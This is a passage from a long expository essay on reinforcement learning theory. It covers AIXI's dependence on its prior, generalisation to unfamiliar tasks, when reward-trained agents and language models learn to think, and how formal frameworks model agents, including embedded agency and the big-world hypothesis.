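for some small number ε. As long as the squirrel stays with its oak, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same experiences, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.1, the squirrel always thinks that hell is ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture, a probability of about 91%. Trying another tree is therefore worth at most 0.09 to it, even if the other tree would in fact give the maximum of 1. If it expects more than 0.1 from the poor oak, it stays there.

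This prior would do little harm to a predictor. The ordinary environments keep a twentieth of their weight, which is like making each program about four bits longer, so the predictor would make only a small fixed number of extra mistakes. It can correct itself because it sees the right answer whatever it predicted. The squirrel, like any agent, sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it never takes the one that would show its fear is groundless.

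The same construction works for any computable policy, as long as its expected reward does not fall too low. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can keep getting only a third of the bits right forever, while random guessing would get half right. AIXI avoids this failure if it maximises only its next reward, because later punishment then cannot affect its choices.

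Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" that makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds a third prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter accept that such priors are unnatural, but report that no one has managed to define a natural one. One could require programs to be easy to translate into some reference language, but the prior would then depend on which language is chosen. Their theorem shows that maximising expected reward and updating on all the evidence do not guarantee success, because they leave open which prior is sensible. It doesn't show that AIXI would fail with a sensible prior.

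The Bayesian policy does converge to the optimal one in MDPs where the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so a sufficiently patient agent has good reason to test whether the actions it avoids are as bad as it believes. This exception supports the argument for a continuing stream, but it doesn't cover agents with a constant discount factor or worlds with poisonous berries, where a mistake can be permanent.

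Extra exploration can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that one were real. A squirrel that did this would sometimes try another tree. But exploration thorough enough to overcome any prior is dangerous. According to Leike and Hutter, one agent with a guarantee of this kind has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. It may also get permanently trapped and still satisfy the guarantee by behaving optimally there.

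Silver and colleagues set aside universal frameworks such as Hutter's as theoretical and incomputable, and ask instead about intelligence in a given environment. This avoids having to compute AIXI's mixture, but the agent still needs a prior because it has to find out which environment it is in.

### Why an unfamiliar task is partly hidden

Ghosh and colleagues show that this uncertainty changes what a good policy looks like, even if the agent can see everything. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters' enclosure in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it earns the most reward by relying on maps. But if it reads only, say, 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would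 do better there by looking through the windows.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so formally the robot observes the full state. But several ways of reading maps fit all the training examples, and those examples don't determine which is right for the new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues treat this unknown as a hidden part of the state. They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP* (a POMDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state). At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn at random according to its probability given the training data. The agent sees the states of this MDP but not which MDP it is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return on the test if the prior over MDPs is right.

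The best policy for this problem can include actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs. Looking through the windows is one such action, because in every zoo a robot that knew how to read the map would use it instead. The best policy also generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which MDP the agent is in. This is true even when no cue disappears from view, unlike in the T-maze.

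Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothes. The agent has to name the item in each picture. It loses 1 point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. A standard algorithm learned to give each picture one fixed answer, so when it misread a new picture, it kept repeating the mistake. Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the episode ends after 20 guesses.

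| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always give the likelier label | 4 |
| Guess at random each time, favouring the likelier label 2 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Give the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

The second strategy is the best one that doesn't use memory. Its odds are the ratio of the square roots of the two probabilities. The agent has learned the labels of all the training pictures, so it never makes a mistake on them and gains nothing from knowing what to do after one. Reward in training therefore doesn't favour learning the third strategy.

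Training can make generalisation worse. In a Procgen maze game with only 50 training levels, a standard agent's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started with. Ghosh and colleagues' method avoided this decline. It trains four policies on different samples of the levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them so that any action favoured by at least one policy is kept. With 200 training levels, it outperformed the standard method on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

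These results favour the history-based framework of Silver and colleagues over the textbook MDP. An agent that remembers its history and cares about its return over its whole life has a reason to try a different label after a mistake. But the order it should try the labels in depends on how likely each one is, and for a new picture those probabilities again depend on the prior.

### What must tasks have in common?

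An agent that can't experiment in a new task can only aim for the best average reward across the tasks it might face, and this may be far below what it could get in each one. Suppose a task has two buttons, and the left one gives a reward of 1 in half of all tasks and the right one in the other half. If nothing shows which kind of task it is, every policy gets ½ on average, although 1 is available in each task. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that there are families of tasks in which every policy falls short in this way.

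If the agent can experiment in the new task, its earlier training may help it to learn faster. Ye and colleagues measure this by regret, the total reward the agent loses, compared with the optimal policy, while it learns the new task. If every possible MDP is equally likely, training on other tasks doesn't reduce regret, because those tasks contain no information about the new one. In some other families of tasks, even an agent that knows exactly how likely each task is can't reduce its regret in the long run by more than a constant factor. Early on, however, the benefit can be large. Ye and colleagues describe a method that first collects a small set of policies that together suit most tasks, then eliminates those that fail in the new one. Its regret depends on how varied the family is, not on the number of states and actions.

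Tasks that look similar may still not share what generalisation requires. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, start with tasks that differ only in their rewards. If each task lasts *H* steps and the rewards at each step differ by at most *x*, the value of any policy differs between tasks by at most *Hx*. With 100 steps and a difference of 0.0001, this limit is 0.01, so a good policy for one task is good for all. With a difference of 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because total reward in their setting never exceeds 1.

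They prove that beyond this point generalisation can be extremely hard, even under favourable conditions. In their example, all tasks have the same states, actions and transitions, each task is easy to solve separately, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every task. Yet the number of trials any algorithm needs to find a policy that does well across the tasks can grow exponentially. With two actions and 50 steps there are 2⁵⁰ possible paths, about a million billion, and any of them may be the one that works in every task. The agent can quickly find a good path in one task, but that path may be useless in the next.

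At least when actions have deterministic outcomes that are the same in every task, the problem becomes tractable if the tasks share a policy that is nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. The agent can then build its policy one step at a time, choosing the action with the best average value over a sample of tasks. Whatever it has done so far, the shared policy is still nearly optimal from its current state.

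Malik and colleagues describe their positive result as preliminary, since few real tasks meet its conditions. Their negative result is about the worst case, so ordinary families of tasks may be easier. Other kinds of shared structure may also help, such as the causal relations that let an agent predict the effects of a known change. But a designer can't assume that training on many similar tasks will make an agent generalise.

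### Who supplies the bias?

Silver and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that the outcome of learning depends on inductive biases, and that innate knowledge, like the newborn gazelle's, "cannot be acquired from experience", because by definition it precedes experience. They expect such knowledge to matter less in richer and longer lives, where an agent needs more knowledge than anyone could build in.

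That last point is convincing for knowledge of particular facts, such as where the lions are, but less so for inductive bias. The more an agent has to learn for itself, the more it depends on generalising correctly from its experience.

Silver and colleagues note that one can treat reproductive success as a reward that evolution maximises. On this view, animals that generalised badly left fewer offspring, so reward selected the biases that guide generalisation, but over generations rather than within a life. The gazelle's fear of lions then comes from its ancestors' extensive experience rather than its own. This is a reasonable account of animals, but it weakens the claim about learning, because a single agent that learns from its own rewards doesn't have millions of ancestors to learn from. Even evolved biases can fail in surroundings unlike those in which they evolved.

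Sutton is more sceptical about generalisation in artificial agents than the 2021 paper is. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, "will not make you generalize well". In his view, it finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but when several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours those that generalise better. He thinks that when networks do generalise well, researchers have tried different designs until they found one that did. He also said that there are very few automated techniques for promoting transfer, and that modern deep learning uses none of them.

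Patel objected that language models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require combining many techniques. Sutton replied that nobody knows what such models have already seen, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it doesn't count as generalisation. Another critic, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, answered the complaint that current systems generalise poorly outside their training with "So do humans." This is a fair point about the standard of comparison, but it doesn't explain what makes humans or current systems generalise when they do.

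I think Sutton goes too far if he means that the algorithms have no preferences of their own. The maze agent preferred colour to shape, and the CoinRun agent learned to find coins in places where it had never seen one. Its designers had chosen the network and the range of coin positions, but nobody had specified which of the two remaining rules it should prefer. Sutton is right that nothing guarantees that such preferences suit the task, since the same kind of learner had earlier preferred running past the coin.

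He is more optimistic about a related problem, in which training on something new makes a network forget what it learned before. In his later interview with Sequoia Capital, he called this "totally curable" using the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. A cure would help an agent in a continuing stream keep what it has learned about coins while it learns about something else, but it would not help the agent choose which way to run the first time the coin moves.

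## When does maximising reward produce thinking?

An agent that finds the coin in an unusual place might do better if it stopped to think before running. But it is strange for a reward maximiser to think, because thinking takes time, earns no reward itself and changes nothing outside the agent. Even so, language models rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems have learned to write pages of reasoning before they answer. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work out when this should happen.

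### Thoughts as actions

Their *thought MDP* adds to an ordinary MDP a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for which thought state each thought action leads to. At every step the agent either acts or thinks. An ordinary action changes the environment and may bring a reward, but doesn't change the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state and brings a reward of 0. The policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so a squirrel at a fork might go left when it has food in mind and right when it has water in mind. The Sokoban agents planned inside the network's computation for each move, but here the policy has to choose to think, which uses a step.

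Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent could put off a punishment by thinking forever. They also assume that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. This last assumption holds for a chess position but not for an encounter with a lion.

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose a policy thinks *k* times and then follows a course of action worth *v*. Each thought delays every later reward by one step, so with a discount factor of γ, the policy is worth only γᵏ*v* before the first thought. Since thinking doesn't make any new action available, another policy could follow the same course of action immediately and get the full *v*. A policy that thinks forever is even worse, because it gets no reward. If γ is 0.9, three thoughts reduce the value by 27%.

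### Why an imperfect agent thinks

Learning algorithms don't start with an optimal policy. They start with some other policy and improve it. In the basic step, policy improvement, the algorithm works out what each action would be worth if the agent followed its *present* policy afterwards, and switches to the best one. In environment state *s*, a thought that leads to thought state τ′ is worth

γ*v*(*s*, τ′)

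Hanna and Corrado prove that if policy improvement replaces an action with this thought, then *v*(*s*, τ′) must be greater than *v*(*s*, τ), where τ is the present thought state and τ′ is the new one. The agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new thought state must have a value over 11% higher to make up for the lost step.

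Their example is a row of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states, and it always moves left in the first and right in the second. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival, γ is 0.9, and the agent is in the first thought state, three moves from the goal. Moving right has a value of 0 under the present policy, because the agent would then go left again. Changing its thought state has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, because the agent would then move right until it reached the goal. After one round of policy improvement, the agent therefore thinks first, by changing its thought state, and then walks to the goal.

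Next to the goal, however, moving right is worth 1 and thinking only 0.9, so the agent learns in the first round to move right without thinking. In the second round this makes moving right the better choice from two moves away (0.9 against 0.81), and in the third round from three moves away (0.81 against 0.73). After four rounds the agent acts directly when near the goal and still thinks first when far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

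So thinking appears because the policy is bad in one thought state and good in another, and it disappears once learning has improved the policy in the bad state. If the agent had moved left in both thought states, switching between them would have been useless. Like choosing an option, entering a thought state can select a skill that lasts many steps, but only if the policy already contains that skill.

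Thinking can also make a reward easier to find. Suppose an agent normally reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts, but reaches it once in 10 after having a certain thought. If the agent has this thought in 5% of its attempts, it reaches the goal that way about 5 times in every 1,000 attempts, which gives it more successes to learn from.

In a row of ten positions, learning can soon correct every mistake, but real problems are too varied for that. There are about 60 billion billion ways to choose five four-digit numbers, so an agent that adds them without ever thinking would need either an enormous table of sums or a network that can add all five at once. An agent with limited capacity may never reach the stage at which thinking becomes unnecessary.

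### Where the useful habits come from

A language model's thoughts are text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program that checks its output may look only at the final answer. Hanna and Corrado count whatever this checker ignores as the thought state. For example, the checker ignores the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model puts between two special markers. The theorem then predicts that training will favour reasoning if a model already answers better after reasoning than without it.

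The researchers tested this condition on eleven open models by asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers. Asked for the total at once, the models were right between 0% and 7.2% of the time. With the partial sums added to the prompt, they were right between 28.5% and 96.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, went from 5% to 96%. The test shows that these models do better from a good thought state, but not that they can reach it unaided, because the researchers supplied the partial sums and left the models only one addition to do.

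Hanna and Corrado's other experiment covers the whole process on a small scale. An agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid and can output the letters A and B, which have no effect on the grid. It first learned to imitate another agent that wandered between two corners and output A before heading for the bottom right and B before heading for the top left. The researchers then gave it a reward of 1 only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, a task it had never seen. It soon learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second.

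A pretrained agent that could not output letters learned much more slowly. It had to start its old habits in other ways, such as by moving down two or three times in a row. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, with or without the letters, because they never found the reward. The successful agent learned its skills through imitation and used reward to learn when to apply each one.

### Does reward create reasoning or draw it out?

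Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether the same is true of language models. The usual training method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives correct answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

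*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training to test whether it creates new abilities, allowing each model many attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so repeated attempts reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. The table shows the results for one model on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

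| Training steps | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues checked some hard problems by hand and found at least one properly reasoned solution for nearly all of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern. By contrast, a model that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than the original, however many attempts they were given.

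Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that training may need to change little about a model. They let an untrained model write a solution, but replaced its next token wherever the trained version would have chosen a different one. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Changing only the first word to "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Like the letter A on the grid, that word starts a habit the model already has. But the later replacements added more than the first word did, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect.

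*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in models whose reasoning mode users can switch off. Researchers rewarded one of them, Qwen3-8B, for correct answers with the mode off. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as it went back to reasoning at length.

### Would longer training add more?

One reply is that these studies stopped training too soon. A 2025 project called ProRL argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the original can't solve even with many attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training had apparently levelled off, yet 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in a separate test in the same paper, the original model was given 64 attempts at each of the 29 problems that training seemed to have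 made solvable, and it solved them all.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined twenty released models, including ProRL's second version, on physics and mathematics. A model can score higher because it finishes more often within the length limit, makes fewer mistakes, or solves problems that were previously beyond it. At the length limit used in its training, ProRL's gain in physics came entirely from finishing more often. Across all twenty models, newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. This is strong evidence about these models, but all of them started from versions that could already reason at length, so reward had less to add. Yang also allowed only eight attempts per problem when deciding what a model could not solve.

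A falling total can also hide some new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, during training, the model began to solve some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. At the same time, it stopped solving others, which the paper attributes to overtraining.

### Building a procedure from its parts

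The clearest evidence that reward can create a new procedure comes from an artificial language in which researchers control everything a model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. If *ae* contracts to *c*, and *bc* contracts to *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and finally *a*. They then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to a given letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would exceed this limit, so the model needs shortcuts such as going from *bae* straight to *a*.

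Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first improved at single rules, then found valid shortcuts and reused them. The limit on length made the shortcuts necessary, much as limits on memory and computation give an agent a reason to form abstractions.

The reward did not depend on whether each step was valid, so a false shortcut that happened to end in the right letter earned full reward. Training still made false shortcuts rare, because it compared successful answers with failed ones, and false steps were more common in the failed ones. A model trained only to imitate its own successful answers copied their false steps along with the valid ones.

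The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. Models that had often seen several contractions in a row developed the shortcuts, while models that had seen about as many contractions but fewer in a row did much worse. In a similar test, Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits. The researchers looked for a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required, and the model used it correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits they checked.

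*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why such training sometimes fails completely. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. Models learned one or both operations from examples, then received rewards for correctly carrying out sequences of two to four operations. The table shows their accuracy on a single attempt.

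| What the model had learned first | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after reward | Gemma-3-1B, before and after reward |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Qwen could carry out each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it received no reward to learn from. Gemma succeeded in the second row because it could already solve a few training problems occasionally, which was enough to start learning. The training logs show that before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts.

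Whether a model ever succeeds before reward training explains much of the disagreement. If it already solves a problem occasionally, reward makes it succeed more often. If it has the necessary skills and sometimes combines them by chance, reward can make it combine them reliably. If it never succeeds, reward does nothing. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found the same boundary with arithmetic stories. Their model had learned from stories of 2 to 10 operations. Rewards on stories of 11 to 14 operations increased the number of longer stories it could solve at all, while rewards on the familiar lengths only made it more reliable at those lengths. When they moved the stories to a new setting, reward training failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if it had made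 up 1%.

A model's earlier training may matter more than its size. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that adding mathematical text to a small model's pretraining increased its later gains from reward training far more than making the model four times as large. They also found that reward training increased the number of problems solved within 32 attempts, unless the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions. They attribute the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed to that imitation stage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' main mathematics models also skipped that stage, and the decline in those models appeared at more than 32 attempts.

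Easy tasks can partly substitute for pretraining. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that a simple transformer rewarded only for its final answers can learn to follow a chain of links step by step, and then handle longer chains than it trained on. The training tasks must include enough short chains, because learning becomes infeasible as their share shrinks towards zero. Here the designer makes the first successes possible by choosing the environment instead of supplying examples of reasoning.

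### Proofs that nobody had written

If a model proves an open conjecture, it can't have copied the proof from its training text, so it does more than repeat solutions it has read. But the proof doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim about what reward adds, because a model that has only been pretrained can also combine ideas in new ways, and the proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible.

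Long proofs make the distinction between reliability and new ability less important. Suppose a model can't correct its mistakes and gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time. It has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing the proof. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.9%, the chance rises to 37%. On a test of single steps, this would look like a slight improvement in something the model could already do, but it would give the model a realistic chance of completing a proof that it previously had almost no chance of completing.

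None of this shows that reward alone would have been enough. Yue and colleagues point out that programs for Go and Atari games often learn from scratch, whereas a language model has too many possible outputs to find a reward that way. If it chose each token at random from 100,000, it would have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a particular ten-token answer. AlphaZero had few legal moves to choose from and played against itself, so even its earliest games usually gave it a win or loss to learn from. A language model needs pretraining to get its first correct answers, and those answers determine which kinds of reasoning the reward can strengthen.

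## What does the framework leave out about the agent?

Hanna and Corrado had to add thought states to the standard model before they could work out when an agent should think. Silver and colleagues define an agent without such states, as the function *A*ₜ = α(*H*ₜ), which gives an action for every history but leaves out how the agent gets from the history to the action. By this definition, a squirrel that plans its routes is the same agent as one that looks up the same moves in a table, and no reward function can distinguish them. A theorist needs further notation to write down how they differ.

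### Same function, different mechanism

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that the definitions of agent and environment are symmetric. An agent turns histories into actions and an environment turns histories into observations, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definition of an agent requires so little that an oak would qualify if it drops nuts when a squirrel shakes it, with dropping nuts as its action.

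Even learning is hard to identify in the function. Suppose a squirrel visits the left tree until it has failed there twice, then visits the right tree. We would say it has learned something, but it has followed the same function throughout. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds a "learning rule", which takes the history so far and picks a policy from a given set. Whether the squirrel learns then depends on the set. If the set contains only "always left" and "always right", the rule switches from one to the other. If it also contains "left until two failures, then right", the rule can pick that policy at the start and never change it.

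Abilities defined by behaviour are easier to express. An agent generalises if it does well in new situations, however it does so. Richens and colleagues extracted their agents' world models from the agents' choices alone. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) also start from behaviour. They merge two histories if the agent would respond in the same way to every possible series of later observations. In the T-maze, "saw the left cue" and "saw the right cue" remain separate for an agent that remembers the cue, but merge for one that always turns left. For an agent without randomness, the resulting groups are the fewest internal states that could produce its behaviour.

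The planner and the table have the same groups, because the groups depend only on behaviour. An agent may also keep track of things that never affect what it does, such as the number of clouds it has seen, and the groups leave these out. So the formalism can express memory as a dependence on the past and a world model as information in the policy, but not planning, which is a particular way of computing the next action.

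### Limits on the agent

Silver and colleagues partly remedy this by limiting the agent's memory and time. They restrict α to a "bounded set" of functions, so the best agent is the best one in that set.

A limit on memory can make planning necessary. Suppose a squirrel has to know the shortest route between any two of 30 trees. A table with the next move for every start and destination has 30 × 29 = 870 entries. If 50 branches connect neighbouring trees, a map of them has only 50 entries, though the squirrel also has to store a procedure for searching it. A squirrel with room for 200 entries can't store the table, so it has to store the map and search it to plan each route.

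Real time can have the opposite effect. If searching the map takes five steps and a hawk arrives in three, the squirrel needs a ready answer. An agent does nothing while it computes, so a slow planner and a quick table are different functions. A planner that always finishes within one step is still indistinguishable from the table.

However, Silver and colleagues don't specify which functions the bounded set contains, and they write that their paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent". Martin and colleagues define their bounded agent more explicitly. It has a finite set of internal states, a policy that chooses actions based on the internal state and the current observation, and a fixed filter on what it perceives, as when a robot can process only part of its camera's image. When memory is limited, how the agent uses it affects reward. *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained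 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that allocating limited memory well can restore an agent's performance to nearly optimal.

### The missing model of an agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan) argues that this neglect of the agent is typical of the field. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. An algorithm such as Q-learning describes only one way an agent could work. Without a standard model, the paper argues, researchers struggle to define even the difference between model-based and model-free agents, although a few precise definitions exist. The Sokoban agent, for example, is hard to classify because its training was model-free but its weights turned out to contain part of a transition model.

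The second dogma in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. The theory of MDPs encourages this view, because every MDP has an optimal policy for the agent to find. The paper argues for treating learning as endless adaptation instead, and acknowledges that this raises awkward questions, such as how to evaluate a learner that has no optimal solution to reach. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis. The paper's first criticism applies to Silver and colleagues more than its second does, because they describe the environment as the problem and the agent as the solution, but also want agents that keep adapting throughout a long life.

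Hamidi and Deacon object that the 2024 paper never defines adaptation, and they take their own definition from evolution. In their view, adaptation combines the pursuit of known goals with an open-ended search for novelty, in which anything that meets a minimum standard survives. A squirrel rewarded for each step that brings it closer to an oak behind a long fence may get stuck at the fence, whereas one that looks for places it has never been will eventually go round. Evolution normally works over generations, but they cite theories in which patterns of activity in a single brain copy themselves, vary and compete.

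Hamidi and Deacon also ask where an agent's goals come from. Reward may come from the body's need to keep its temperature or blood sugar within limits, and evolution set those limits. But evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so they look for the origin of agency in chemistry. A candle flame uses up the wax that keeps it burning, while a bacterium works to preserve the conditions it depends on. In their minimal model of a self-preserving system, a set of reactions makes catalysts and supplies material for a second process, which assembles a container. The container keeps the catalysts together, so each process prevents the other from exhausting itself.

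Hamidi and Deacon concede that they haven't shown how such a process could start Darwinian selection in a brain, or that such a minimal kind of agency can account for human agency. If they are right, their theory explains why a squirrel has goals of its own while a robot has only its engineer's. But a planner and a lookup table could both keep a body alive, so the theory doesn't fill the gap in the formalism. The origin of a goal also doesn't determine which abilities are needed to achieve it, since a robot built to gather nuts has to find them just as the squirrel does.

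### When the agent is part of the world

The framework also separates the agent from everything else. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) examine what happens without that separation. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head. AIXI is an agent of this type. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as it is.

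Emmy can't store a complete description of her world, which includes her own memory. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose her memory holds 1,000 bits and the rest of the world contains a million. A full record of the present state would take 1,001,000 bits, and a record of her memory alone would fill all 1,000 bits she has.

She might still know how her world began and what its laws are, if they are simple enough. She would then have the right model but couldn't work out most of its consequences. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

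If the right model is missing, even careful updating can go wrong. Suppose Emmy watches a fair coin but can consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or that it lands heads two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ten ahead, she is over 99.9% sure of the second hypothesis, and whenever tails are ten ahead, she is equally sure of the first. With a fair coin, both will happen again and again, so her beliefs never settle.

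Choosing an action becomes difficult too. A theorist can compare two policies by swapping one function α for another and leaving the environment alone. But Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her environment, and she may be able to predict it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proves "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". It then takes the $5. "I take $10" is now false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, so the second half of the proved statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a result about statements that follow from their own provability, the agent will find this proof if it searches for long enough.

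An agent doesn't have to be built this way, and people manage to take the $10, but the example shows that an embedded agent needs a sound way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. The framework takes this for granted. An embedded agent also needs to know about itself, as a squirrel deciding where to bury a nut should consider whether it will remember the place. In the standard framework, the squirrel's future choices belong to α, so a model of the environment's transitions doesn't include them.

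### The big-world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big-world hypothesis applies the difference in size to reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to Amii (2023), Javed concluded in a talk that such an agent can't represent the optimal policy or value function even with unlimited data.

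Learning can also make up for a small memory. Suppose a squirrel can remember only one rule, "acorns are on the left" or "acorns are on the right", and moves every 100 days between a wood where they are on the left and a wood where they are on the right. If it never changes its rule, it finds acorns on half the days. If it changes its rule after each failure, it fails on only one day in 100. A squirrel that could remember one rule for each wood could stop learning once it knew both. The woods and the reward are the same for both squirrels, so the first squirrel's need to keep learning comes from its small memory.

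Not everyone accepts that the world will always be too big. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts that hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. This holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, partly because they favour simple functions. If a large enough network could capture the rules behind the world's complexity, an agent trained in a simulation of the world should cope with the real one without further learning. But, like Emmy, such an agent might still know the rules and be unable to compute what follows from them.

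Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give the hypothesis a mathematical form without choosing a memory limit by hand. Their environment is a computation that can run any program and in which each part depends only on its neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which the eight cells around each cell help determine its next colour. An agent is a pattern in a finite group of cells and receives observations through the cells at its boundary. The grid is always larger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, for every such agent, some sequences of inputs and outputs are always beyond its capacity.

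They also prove that if everything that reaches an embedded agent passes through its input, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one in a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states. So embedding doesn't by itself rule out treating the agent and its environment as two interacting systems. But this treatment requires the boundary between them to stay fixed, which is a strong assumption for an animal that grows, gets injured and eventually dies.

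Their argument for endless learning is less convincing, because it depends on a special objective, "interactivity". This is

*K*(future) − *K*(future | past)

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, first from nothing and then with the past available. Always going left scores close to zero, because a short program is enough in both cases. Tossing a coin for each move also scores close to zero, because the past doesn't help to predict the tosses. A bird that repeats yesterday's long and complicated song scores well, although it learns nothing new.

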